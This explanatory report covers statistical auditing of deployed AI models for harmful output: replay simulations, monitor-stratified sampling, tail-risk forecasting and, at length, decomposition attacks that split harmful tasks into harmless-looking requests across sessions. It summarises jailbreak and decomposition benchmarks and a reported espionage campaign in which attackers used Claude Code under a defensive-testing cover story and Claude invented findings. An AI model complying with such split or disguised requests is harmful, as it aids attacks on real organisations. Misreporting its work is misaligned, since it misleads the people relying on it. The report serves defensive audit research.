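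To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Apart from chance, any gap between the rate in these replays and the live rate must come from the replay environment. A gap between these replays and those of GPT-5.2's conversations must come from changes in what users send. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, appear to come from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software behind the live product, and they say they have since fixed it.

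Changes in what users send still reduce accuracy. When the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent traffic. An outside auditor without access to OpenAI's logs would lose roughly that much accuracy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds a check on whether chance alone could explain a gap. If the simulated and real rates were truly equal, their ratio would be within a factor of

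exp[1.645 · √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)]

about 90 percent of the time, where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of cases found in the simulation and in real use. With 3 simulated cases of calculator hacking and about 246 real ones, the factor is 2.6. The approximation is rough for so few cases, but a factor of 21 is far outside it.

For GPT-5.5, the card compares real traffic with a replay of the same traffic. The median gap between the two was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The gaps for disallowed content were mostly consistent with chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Each such change also makes the accuracy of past forecasts weaker evidence that a new forecast will be accurate.

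The GPT-5.4 errors were lopsided too. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of 2, and all five were too low. An auditor basing a certificate on the simulation would have to allow for this, for example by treating the next behaviour as a random draw from the same population as these 20. The chance that the simulation underestimates its rate by more than it did for any of the 20 is then 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. To allow for an error that large and still certify a rate below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would have to show that the simulated rate was 21 times lower, which takes about 629,000 clean responses instead of 29,956. The total chance of false certification would be nearly 10 percent, because sampling error adds another 5 percent. Even this is optimistic, because the researchers chose the 20 categories and a new kind of harm may behave differently.

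### Audits of live traffic

Once the model is in use, the operator can audit real sessions. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool-using activity in the external deployment of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model. A monitor can scan every session, but people can read only a small fraction of them, so an auditor can have people read every session the monitor flags and a random sample of the rest.

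This is stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the population into groups (strata) and samples each at its own rate. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses using it to audit online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, where auditors could adapt the sampling to particular risks or types of content.

Suppose that reviewers find H harmful sessions among the flagged ones. They also read n of the N₀ unflagged sessions and find h harmful ones. If N is the total number of sessions, the estimated harm rate is

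(H + h · N₀/n)/N.

Each unflagged session in the sample represents N₀/n sessions. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) uses the same weights to check machine-made labels on 19,405 records by reviewing a sample of 1,000. Its reviewers could not see the machine's labels. That precaution is sensible here too, because someone who knows that the monitor passed a session may read it less carefully. The general rule, given in *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), is to weight each item by one over its probability of selection. This makes the estimate correct on average, but items with a small chance of selection get very large weights.

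Take the example service with its million sessions a month. The monitor flags 5,000, and reviewers find 60 harmful ones among them. They then read 10,000 of the 995,000 unflagged sessions and find no harm. The estimated harm rate is 60 in a million, well below the limit of 100. For the upper bound, the auditor replaces h/n with its Clopper-Pearson bound, which is 0.03 percent for 10,000 clean sessions. That allows up to 298 harmful sessions among the unflagged ones, and 358 in total:

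| Unflagged sessions read, all harmless | Upper bound on unflagged harmful sessions | Upper bound on the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2,976 | 3,036 |
| 10,000 | 298 | 358 |
| 30,000 | 99 | 159 |
| 74,500 | 40 | 100 |

All the uncertainty comes from the unflagged sessions, because the reviewers have read every flagged one. A single harmful session among the 10,000 would raise the estimate by 99.5 sessions, from 60 to about 160 in a million.

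To certify this service, the auditor must read about 74,500 unflagged sessions and find no harm in them. A simple random sample that allows no harm needs only 29,956 sessions, but a service with 60 harmful sessions in a million would pass just 17 percent of the time. A simple random sample of 79,500 sessions, which takes as much reading as the stratified audit, could allow three harmful sessions, but the same service would still pass only 30 percent of the time. That service is certain to pass the stratified audit if the monitor flagged all 60 harmful sessions.

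The certificate can be reliable even if the monitor is poor. If the monitor misses many harmful sessions, they stay in the unflagged group, so the sample will tend to include some of them and the service will tend to fail certification. However, reviewers must recognise harm when they read it, and they cannot do so if the harm is spread over several sessions.

An auditor can divide the unflagged sessions further by the monitor's score and read more of the suspicious ones. *Finite-sample certification of coverage regret for budgeted document selection* (2026) gives conditions under which a similar design works for document search. The auditor records an easily measured feature of every item, sets the labelling rate for each stratum before the audit, and applies that rate to every item in it. *CleanScore* (2026) recommends assigning more labels to strata that are large or vary a lot, and using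 pilot data for any adjustments to that allocation. But its error bound is much too loose for rare harm. Adapted to harmful-or-not labels, it would put a margin of about 1.35 percent around the rate in the example with 10,000 unflagged sessions, about 45 times as wide as the exact margin.

Auditors should also weight the groups if they pool them. Without weights, the 60 harmful sessions among the 15,000 that reviewers read would give a rate of 0.4 percent, about 67 times the estimated rate for the service. For this reason, *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, keeps its proportional sample separate from its specially selected one and computes every rate that describes the traffic from the proportional sample alone.

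Weighting can also make rare harm easier to measure before release. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model to give harmful answers more often, samples from the altered version, and weights the answers to estimate the original model's rate. The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It handles one prompt at a time, so an auditor would still need a sample of prompts that represents real use.

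### From a small test to a large deployment

A test can also miss harm because it is much smaller than the deployment. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of including it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a test in which none occurred. They extrapolate from few prompts to many, whereas SABER, described earlier, extrapolates from few attempts to many on the same prompts. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities can differ between prompts even when all are far below 1 percent, so a test without a failure can still show which prompts came closest to causing one.

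Jones and colleagues forecast the largest of these probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in n reaches. According to extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums), the upper tail of a distribution has one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, for the score −ln(−ln p), where p is a prompt's elicitation probability. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score then falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, and −ln Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

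Suppose the top 1 percent of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1 percent at least 10⁻⁴. Narrowing to a tenth as many prompts has shrunk the exponent from −6 to −4, or by a third. The method assumes that each further tenfold narrowing shrinks it by another third. The exponent for the top 0.01 percent is then −2.67, a probability of 0.2 percent, and for the top 0.001 percent it is −1.78, or 1.7 percent. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no failures, but among 100,000 prompts the worst would fail about once in 60 attempts.

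The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

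Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one response. If pᵢ is the chance that the response to prompt i fails, this chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts had an average error of 1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 20. They found that the chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce one.

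A developer can use forecasts with errors of this size as a warning, but not as the basis for a certificate. Jones and colleagues do not give the probability that a forecast is too low, and they leave uncertainty estimates to future work. The method also assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They did not study changes in that distribution, and they note that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. Finally, the straight line is fitted to only ten scores, and the test may not reach far enough into the tail for the Gumbel shape to hold.

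### Traffic and harms outside the simulation

OpenAI's main study of GPT-5.4 covers only part of the company's traffic. It leaves out the API, through which other companies build products on the model, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. If a share x of all sessions is outside the sampled traffic, an upper bound of θ on the harm rate in the sampled traffic gives a bound of θ(1 − x) + x on the overall rate. With 1 percent of sessions left out, the overall bound is more than 1 in 100, however large the sample. A tighter bound requires an assumption about how the excluded users behave, which is hard to defend if some of them are attackers.

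OpenAI has run separate simulations of coding agents, using its own employees' work. Because an agent's tools can change files or send data, a second model imitated the tools' outputs. When this model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls, a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing. For GPT-5.6 the figure was 42 percent. OpenAI describes these results as a signal about internal risk and not a direct measure of safety among outside customers, who use the agents differently.

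The forecasts also cover only what the model writes, before any other safeguards act. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) predicted that 99.9534 percent of responses would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 responses. OpenAI expected users to see fewer violations, because other safeguards can stop a response after the model has written it.

Each grader labels only the final response, and the simulation ends there. Step 1 removes all later messages, so the data do not show what a user would have asked after reading the new model's answer. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. That supports simulating a single turn to forecast average rates, but someone working towards a harmful goal may depend on follow-up questions much more than an ordinary user does.

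OpenAI removes account identifiers before the analysis to protect users' privacy, so two prefixes from one person look like prefixes from two people. The rate per response is still correct, but nobody can tell from these data how many accounts received harmful responses, or whether several responses served the same task. This analysis would therefore also miss the 40 campaigns in the example service. OpenAI has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, according to the GPT-5.6 card, but the simulation does not forecast how often those patterns occur.

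## Harmful tasks whose separate requests look harmless

A certificate for single responses can also limit how often harmful tasks are completed, provided that completing a task requires at least one response that is harmful in itself. Suppose a task takes k requests, and each has at most a probability p of getting such a response. The chance of getting at least one is at most the sum of the k separate chances, so it is at most kp. For six requests with p at 1 in 10,000, the bound is 6 in 10,000. It holds however the responses depend on one another. If the six responses are always either all harmful or all harmless, the chance is lower, at most 1 in 10,000.

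In this argument, p must hold for the attacker's own requests, but the example service's certificate covers an average over a million sessions. The certificate still limits how many tasks can contain a harmful response. If fewer than 100 sessions in a month contain one, and each session serves at most one task, then fewer than 100 tasks can contain one.

The argument fails when the harm arises only from combining the responses. Suppose a shop owner splits the four-digit code of a safe between two employees, giving one a random number from 0000 to 9999 and the other the code minus that number, plus 10,000 if the result is negative. Each number alone is equally likely to be anything from 0000 to 9999, whatever the code is, so neither employee learns anything about the code. Together they can always open the safe. Here p is exactly zero. The bound kp still holds, but it limits the chance of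 a harmful response, and this task always succeeds without one.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives a less tidy example from an OpenAI threat report. (The paper is a revised version of the one on covert adversaries cited earlier.) People applying for remote jobs under false identities asked a model for help with each stage of recruitment, such as cover letters and interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same help, so a judge who reads only one request has little reason to object.

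Correlation between sessions is a separate problem and easier to handle, because an auditor can correct for it by changing the sample's size or design.

### A hundred campaigns in the example service

Suppose attackers start 100 campaigns on the example service in one month. Each campaign needs answers to six requests, sent in separate sessions. The model answers each request with probability 95 percent, independently of the others. A campaign gets all six answers with probability 0.95⁶, or 73.5 percent, so the attackers complete about 74 tasks. They use 600 sessions, which is 0.06 percent of the month's traffic. None of the 600 responses is harmful in itself, so an auditor who labels every session correctly records no harm events.

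The number of campaigns in this example, 100, is arbitrary. Six is the average number of steps in DecompBench, a test of AI agents described below. The 95 percent is close to a rate measured in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which split 600 harmful goals into 3,000 neutral-looking questions and sent them to eight models. One of these models, Qwen3-32B, answered 94.7 percent of the questions without refusing any part. The example assumes independence, and that a task needs all six answers, to keep the calculation simple. The audit's result is zero because its scoring rule considers one session at a time.

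The number of completed tasks changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Tasks completed out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Six requests, each answered 95% of the time, independently | 74 |
| The same, but refusals may depend on one another in any way | 70 to 95 |
| The same as the first row, but with 25 requests | 28 |
| Six requests, each answered in full 79% of the time | 24 |
| Six requests, each answered at least in part 98% of the time | 90 |

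The second row uses the same reasoning as kp. Each request fails 5 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one of the six fails is at most 30 percent. The last two rows use the rates that Liao and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2, which refused 1.8 percent of the questions outright and another 19.2 percent in part. The result is 90 tasks if partial answers are good enough and 24 if they are not. In every row, the session audit still records no harm.

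A larger sample doesn't reveal the split tasks. An auditor who draws 29,956 sessions for the ordinary certificate will read 18 of the attackers' requests on average and correctly label each one harmless. An auditor who reads all million sessions will read all 600 requests and label them the same way. The upper bound on the rate of harmful sessions falls from 1 in 10,000 to zero. Both bounds are correct, because the true rate in this example is zero, but the attackers have still completed 74 harmful tasks. More data reduces the uncertainty about the rate per session, but to count the tasks, the auditor would still need to link the sessions.

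### The idea before the benchmarks

Before the experiments, Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that no system of refusal or censorship can guarantee safety, because some harmful tasks are combinations of harmless ones that a censored model will solve. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) credit them with this argument in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*.

Jones and his co-authors extended the idea to attackers with two models, a capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that does not. (This is not the later forecasting study by Jones, Tong and colleagues.) Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The attacker can give the difficult part to the capable model and the easy part to the weak one, so the capable model never produces anything harmful.

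In one of their experiments, the task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The 300 cases paired each of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws. Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded in none of them, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in at most 3.3 percent. Together they succeeded in 42.7 percent. The result depended heavily on the weak model. Claude 3 Opus combined with the smaller Llama 2 13B succeeded in only 4 percent, while Mistral 7B succeeded in 24.3 percent alone and 49.7 percent with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw, and no security expert checked its verdicts on the full set.

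This arrangement is hard to audit because the harmful output appears on the attacker's own computer. An auditor who scored every Claude 3 Opus response correctly would find no harm in the sessions behind those successes, because Claude wrote only ordinary code in them.

### Fifty biology questions

Brown and colleagues wanted to measure how much a well-guarded model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Many existing test questions are unsuitable for this, because guarded models answer them directly or weak models already know the answers. The researchers therefore built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a procedure for producing questions that guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong. (A stateful defence is one that keeps track of a user's earlier requests.)

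The procedure started from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. GPT-4.1 rewrote these into more dangerous questions on the same topics. The researchers kept a question only if three strong models that rarely refuse agreed on its answer, which then served as the correct one. They next removed every question that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, used as the guarded model, was willing to answer. Finally, they kept only questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. The main text says that 4,800 candidates shrank to 4,042, then to 1,227, and then to 50 biology questions. (The appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total, a discrepancy that the paper leaves unexplained.)

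In the decomposition tests, a small unguarded model, Qwen2.5-7B, turned each question into several milder ones. The guarded model answered those it was willing to answer, and the small model used the answers to choose an option. A second version used a helper that was better at splitting questions. The misuse rate is the share of the 50 questions answered correctly:

| Method | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
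| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 1.3% | 3.0% | 64.7% |
| Best of four jailbreaks (prompts meant to overcome refusals) | 18.7% | 46.7% | 88.7% |
| Decomposition | 45.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Decomposition, second version | 50.6% | 46.0% | 82.0% |

Decomposition did far better than any of the jailbreaks on GPT-5, but jailbreaks did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already answered most questions when asked directly.

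The rise from 1.3 to about 50 percent overstates what the attacker gains. The published example questions have four options, so someone who guesses every time would score about 25 percent. GPT-5 scored far below that because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If an attacker knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is

s + (1 − s)/4.

A score of 45.3 percent then corresponds to knowing 27 percent of the answers, and 50.6 percent corresponds to 34 percent.

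The small helper model's own ability also contributes. Brown and colleagues say it scores near random guessing when asked directly. When it split the questions and answered all the parts itself, it scored between 27.6 and 33.2 percent, depending on the number of parts. By the same formula, it knew 3 to 11 percent of the answers. GPT-5's contribution is therefore probably closer to 20 percentage points than to 50.

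Fifty questions is also a very small sample. The paper reports margins of 2.5 and 2.2 points for the two decomposition scores, but each attack was run several times on the same questions. If the runs on one question mostly agree, the effective sample is 50, and the standard error for the first score is √(0.453 × 0.547/50), or 7 points. The 95 percent interval then runs from about 31 to 59 percent, which includes the helper's best score of 33.2 percent. A question-by-question comparison might narrow this interval. The results with other models are stronger evidence that the guarded model matters. The same helper reached 79.3 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is too far above 33.2 percent to be due to chance.

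An auditor cannot treat the 50.6 percent misuse rate as an estimate of how often split tasks succeed in general, because only about 1 percent of the candidate questions passed the filters, which favour questions where decomposition should help most. The gains were smaller on 15 cybersecurity questions made in the same way. On the original WMDP questions, which guarded models answer anyway, splitting the question made the answers worse. Choosing the right option also falls far short of carrying out a dangerous task, and the answer key is based on agreement between models instead of expert review.

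GPT-5 (August 2025) and the helper (2024) are both old by now. A newer guarded model might refuse more of the milder questions, but newer open models also need less help. When Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as the helper instead, it scored 68 percent alone and 78 percent with GPT-5. Qwen3-235B scored 73 percent either way, so GPT-5 added nothing. If attackers can freely download a model like Qwen3-235B, the guarded model contributes little to their success on these questions, and its certificate would be a poor measure of the danger they pose.

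The experiment doesn't quite match the calculation for the example service, where a task fails if any of its requests fails. GPT-5 answered only 48.3 percent of the milder questions. If the helper had needed six independent answers, it would have received all six only about 1 percent of the time. Either the refusals clustered on certain questions or the helper could often choose correctly with some answers missing.

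Brown and colleagues also tested whether a judge could simply be more suspicious of single requests. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random request from a harmful task higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, reached 0.60 on split requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. So real split requests contain some trace of their purpose, unlike the two numbers for the safe.

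That trace is too weak to use for counting harmful sessions. When 1 request in 1,000 belonged to a split task and a detector was set to catch 90 percent of those requests, about 0.3 percent of its flags were correct. In the example service, only 0.6 requests in 1,000 belong to split tasks, so an even smaller share of flags would be correct. Reviewers who checked the flags one at a time would also find only harmless responses.

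### Agents that complete one step at a time

An agent can complete a harmful task one step per session, because each step changes files or databases that the next session can use. A chat model's answers, by contrast, have to be assembled elsewhere. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests this with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated office with a database, a code repository, a chat system and file storage. The tasks fall into eight categories, and nearly half involve audit tampering or financial crime.

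The researchers gave each task to an agent once as a single request and once as a series of steps that a language model had written. Each series had three to nine steps, with an average of six. The researchers erased the agent's conversation history after every step but kept its changes to the simulated office. A task counted as complete only if the agent met every condition on a checklist, most of which a program could verify.

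| Agent | Refused the whole task | Refused at least one step | Completed the whole task | Completed the split task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
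| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

These results avoid two weaknesses of the biology questions. An agent is very unlikely to meet a whole checklist by guessing, and the agents include models from 2026. The researchers also gave the undivided tasks to a small model with its refusals removed. It completed none of them, even though it never refused, so the tasks are too hard for at least one weak model without safeguards.

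The two newest commercial agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same companies. Better safety explains at most part of this difference. The newer agents refused more often, but most of their failures were mistakes in carrying out the steps, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking after reading the records. Across the seven agents, refusals accounted for 3 to 32 percent of the failures. A developer who fixed the mistakes without changing the refusals would also make the agent more useful to the attacker.

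If refusals are independent and each task has six steps, the refusal rates imply that every agent except Qwen3-Coder-30B accepts about 97 to 99 percent of individual steps. The 95 percent in the example service is a little low for these agents, but the example also ignores mistakes. At the completion rates in the table, between 32 and 68 of 100 campaigns would succeed, instead of 74.

The benchmark also suggests what an auditor of single requests would record. Three guard models classified each of the 1,522 steps in isolation and labelled 96.5 to 97.3 percent of them benign, so each guard flagged between about 41 and 53 steps. Even if every flagged step came from a different task, each guard would have flagged nothing in at least 200 of the 253 tasks. If the 600 requests in the example service drew flags at the same rate of about 3 percent, and the auditor counted each flag as a harm event,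 the service's rate would rise by 18 harmful sessions in a million. The service could still pass with a threshold of 100.

DecompBench is a limited guide to real attacks. Kothamasu and colleagues ran the four largest agents only once. The 253 tasks come from 101 handwritten templates, so the trials are correlated. Unlike an auditor who reads single sessions, the researchers knew which steps belonged to which task and could inspect the simulated office at the end.

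### Composed risk and its bound

Liao and colleagues define a quantity that a certificate for split tasks would have to limit. An attacker sends k permitted requests in separate sessions, and a composer, which may be a person or another model, combines the answers into one output. The composed risk R is the probability that this output is in a specified set of forbidden outputs, averaged over the sets of requests the attacker might send. R can be high even when the harm rate per response is zero, because its definition does not require any single answer to be harmful.

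They compare R with a reference risk R*. This is the same probability for an ideal model that has learned the patterns in the training data perfectly. The real model's excess loss, Δ, measures how far its answers to permitted requests are from the ideal model's. More exactly, Δ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence per answer, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If Δ is the same for each of the k requests, then

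|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

The proof treats the answers as independent once the requests are fixed, so the divergences of the k answers add up to kΔ. Combining the answers into one output cannot increase the divergence, because the composer adds no information about which model wrote them. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with divergence D assign any event probabilities that differ by at most √(D/2), so the probability of a forbidden output differs between the two models by at most √(kΔ/2). A final step extends the result to the average over requests.

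For six requests and a Δ of 0.0033, the bound is 0.1. If the ideal model's composed risk were 50 percent, the real model's would be between 40 and 60 percent. Once Δ reaches one third, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Δ applies to a whole answer, so for answers of 300 tokens (word fragments), one third is only about 0.001 per token. The real model therefore has to be extremely close to the ideal one for the bound to be informative.

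Liao and colleagues present the theorem as conditional on Δ not growing as models get larger. Under that assumption, the bound tightens and R moves closer to R*, whether R* is high or low. The theorem does not show that larger models must be more dangerous, or that a model can assemble a harmful answer when the ingredients are missing from its training data. Training a model to refuse complicates the result because it deliberately moves the model's answers away from the patterns in the data.

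To base a certificate on the theorem, an auditor would need an upper bound on R* + √(kΔ/2). That would require the ideal model's risk and the real model's distance from it, and nobody has the ideal model. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why improving a model's ordinary answers might raise composed risk than for measuring that risk.

In their experiment with 600 harmful goals, Liao and colleagues varied only the model that answered the questions, and used the same models throughout to split the goals and combine the answers. Four language models then compared the combined outputs in pairs and judged which gave more practical help towards the goal. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to win. GPT-5.2 was also competitive despite many partial refusals, which suggests that incomplete answers can still be useful. These judgements are only relative, and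 some pairs of judges agreed poorly. The researchers say that experts would have to review the outputs before anyone could draw conclusions about real-world harm.

### A reported espionage campaign

Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments do not show how common such attacks are. The most detailed evidence that they happen is Anthropic's own account of one, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

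According to the company, the group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and it combined the results across multiple sessions. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in mainly to approve important stages. The attacks were structured much like the DecompBench tasks, but they had real targets.

The case is weaker evidence for the effect of splitting alone, because the operators also posed as employees of cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They probably would not have needed a cover story if every task had looked ordinary. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The agent's mistakes hindered the attackers, as they did in DecompBench.

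Anthropic does not report how many accounts or sessions the group used, or how a judge would have labelled the separate requests, so outsiders cannot work out how much the campaign would have added to a harm rate per session. Because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, it also cannot know what the group did with others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but such reports can include only operations that a company has noticed.

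GTG-1002 was unusually easy to notice. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, and Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. A monitor could not detect a campaign of six requests in six sessions by that kind of volume.

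## Why request logs cannot reveal the number of completed tasks

To count the split tasks on the example service, an auditor has to know which answers went to the same person. A request log shows which account asked for what, but not where the answers went afterwards. In their August 2026 analysis, Sun and colleagues prove that if attackers use accounts the service cannot connect, an auditor cannot work this out from the log, however long it is.

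A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can tie together, for example through a shared account. An access coalition is a party that can pool all the answers it receives. One person with ten unconnected accounts is one coalition but ten groups, while a company account with several unrelated users is one group but several coalitions. The log shows the groups, but whether anyone completes a task depends on the coalitions.

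### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose a harmful task needs three answers, each harmless in itself, and three accounts each ask for one of them. In one case, a single person owns all three accounts, combines the answers and completes the task. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers who each have an ordinary use for their answer, and nobody completes the task. The wording, accounts, times and order of the requests are the same in both cases.

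A monitor that decides whether to answer each request will behave identically in both worlds. It receives the same first request, so it makes the same decision, provided that any random numbers it uses are also the same. It then receives the same second request after the same history, and so on to the end of the log. If the service answers all three requests, the two logs match in every detail, but a task is completed in only one of the worlds. The number of completed tasks is therefore not identifiable from the log. If the service refuses the request for C, the count is zero in both worlds, but the auditor still cannot tell which world produced the log.

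Better analysis of the log doesn't help either, because suspicion scores, summaries and comparisons of meaning are all calculated from the log and so are the same in both worlds. The proof holds even for a monitor with unlimited computing power that knows exactly which piece of a task each request provides.

The two worlds may not be equally likely. If the three accounts opened within a minute of one another and share an odd turn of phrase, a single owner is the better guess. Sun and colleagues accept that timing and wording can give hints about ownership, and they let their ideal monitor use all of them. But to turn a hint into a probability, the auditor needs to know how often accounts with that pattern have turned out to share an owner, and that knowledge has to come from cases in which someone established the owner by other means.

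### A count between 0 and 25

Suppose a task has three pieces, A, B and C, and the log holds 40 requests for A, 30 for B and 25 for C, all from separate accounts and all answered. Each answer reaches one party, and a party completes the task when it holds all three pieces. If the 95 answers went to 95 different parties, nobody completed the task. If 25 parties each received one A, one B and one C, there were 25 completed tasks, which is the maximum because there are only 25 C's. The same log is consistent with any whole number of completed tasks from 0 to 25.

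A log ten times as long, with 400 requests for A, 300 for B and 250 for C, is consistent with any number of completed tasks from 0 to 250. As a share of the requests for C, the range is still 0 to 100 percent. A larger sample reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't show where each answer went, which is just as uncertain for every new request.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. Some examples:

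- **The number of parties.** If t parties completed the task, they used at least 3t answers, so at most 95 − 2t parties can be behind the log. An auditor who knew that there were at least 60 could conclude that t is at most 17. This doesn't raise the lower end, because even two parties might complete nothing, with one holding every A and B and the other every C.
- **Trusted customers.** If 22 of the 25 requests for C came from customers who certainly kept the answer to themselves, at most 3 tasks were completed.
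- **Ordinary demand.** If ordinary customers ask for C about 20 times a month, about 5 of the 25 requests are unexplained. But a monthly count that averages 20 varies by about 4.5 by chance, so 25 could simply be a busy month.

The upper end of the range is sometimes useful on its own. An auditor whose threshold was 100 completed tasks a month could certify the service for this task, since at most 25 could have been completed. The auditor would have to know the task and its pieces, recognise every request for C, and be sure that attackers had no other source of C. If attackers could get C from another company's model, the limit would rise to 30, the number of requests for B. If parties shared copies, a single C could be used in any number of tasks. The limit is also useless when every piece is in wide demand. If 5,000 customers a month request even the least requested piece, the limit is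 5,000.

### The cost of stopping the tasks

A service can reduce the count to zero by refusing every request for C, but it then also refuses people with honest reasons to ask. Sun and colleagues work out the minimum loss to honest users from stopping harmful tasks when the service cannot tell harmful requests from honest ones.

If a single attacker made one request of each kind, then 39 of the requests for A, 29 for B and 24 for C are benign. Each of the 25 requests for C is equally likely to be the attacker's, so a rule that blocks the attacker's request with probability r also blocks each benign one with probability r, or 24r benign requests on average. Stopping the task with the same probability at A would block 39r benign requests, and at B 29r, so stopping it at C blocks the fewest. If the service can block at most 6 benign requests on average, it can stop the task at most 6/24 of the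 time, and the attacker succeeds at least 75 percent of the time.

For a list of tasks, let D be the sum of these cheapest costs, one for each task, and let B be the number of benign requests that the service is willing to block on average. The lowest success rate that the service can guarantee for every task is

max(0, 1 − B/D).

The service can reach this limit with one random draw per campaign. With probability B/D, it blocks all requests for the cheapest piece of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing. The formula depends on four assumptions:

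- The attacker asks for each piece once and has no other way to complete the task.
- No request provides a piece of two different tasks.
- The service knows which piece of each task has the fewest benign requests.
- Nothing visible to the service makes the attacker's request more likely to be the harmful one than a benign request for the same piece.

The last assumption matters most, because any visible difference would let the service block the attacker more often than the benign users.

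To measure the trade-off, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks made up of 365 pieces, called operations. In a balanced version with one benign request per operation, D is 91, so stopping every task means blocking 91 of 365 benign requests, or 24.93 percent. The share is about a quarter because the average task has about four operations and the service has to block one of them.

The researchers also generated 11,393 benign requests for the same operations, with between 10 and 53 for each. To stop every task, the service would have to block at least 1,998 of these requests, or 17.54 percent. If it may block only 1 percent, the formula gives a success rate of at least 94 percent. Stopping a quarter of the tasks would block only 2.23 percent of the benign requests, because the service can choose the tasks that require blocking the fewest. Overlap between tasks also reduces the number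 blocked. If 80 percent of the operations served more than one task, stopping every task would block 13.41 percent.

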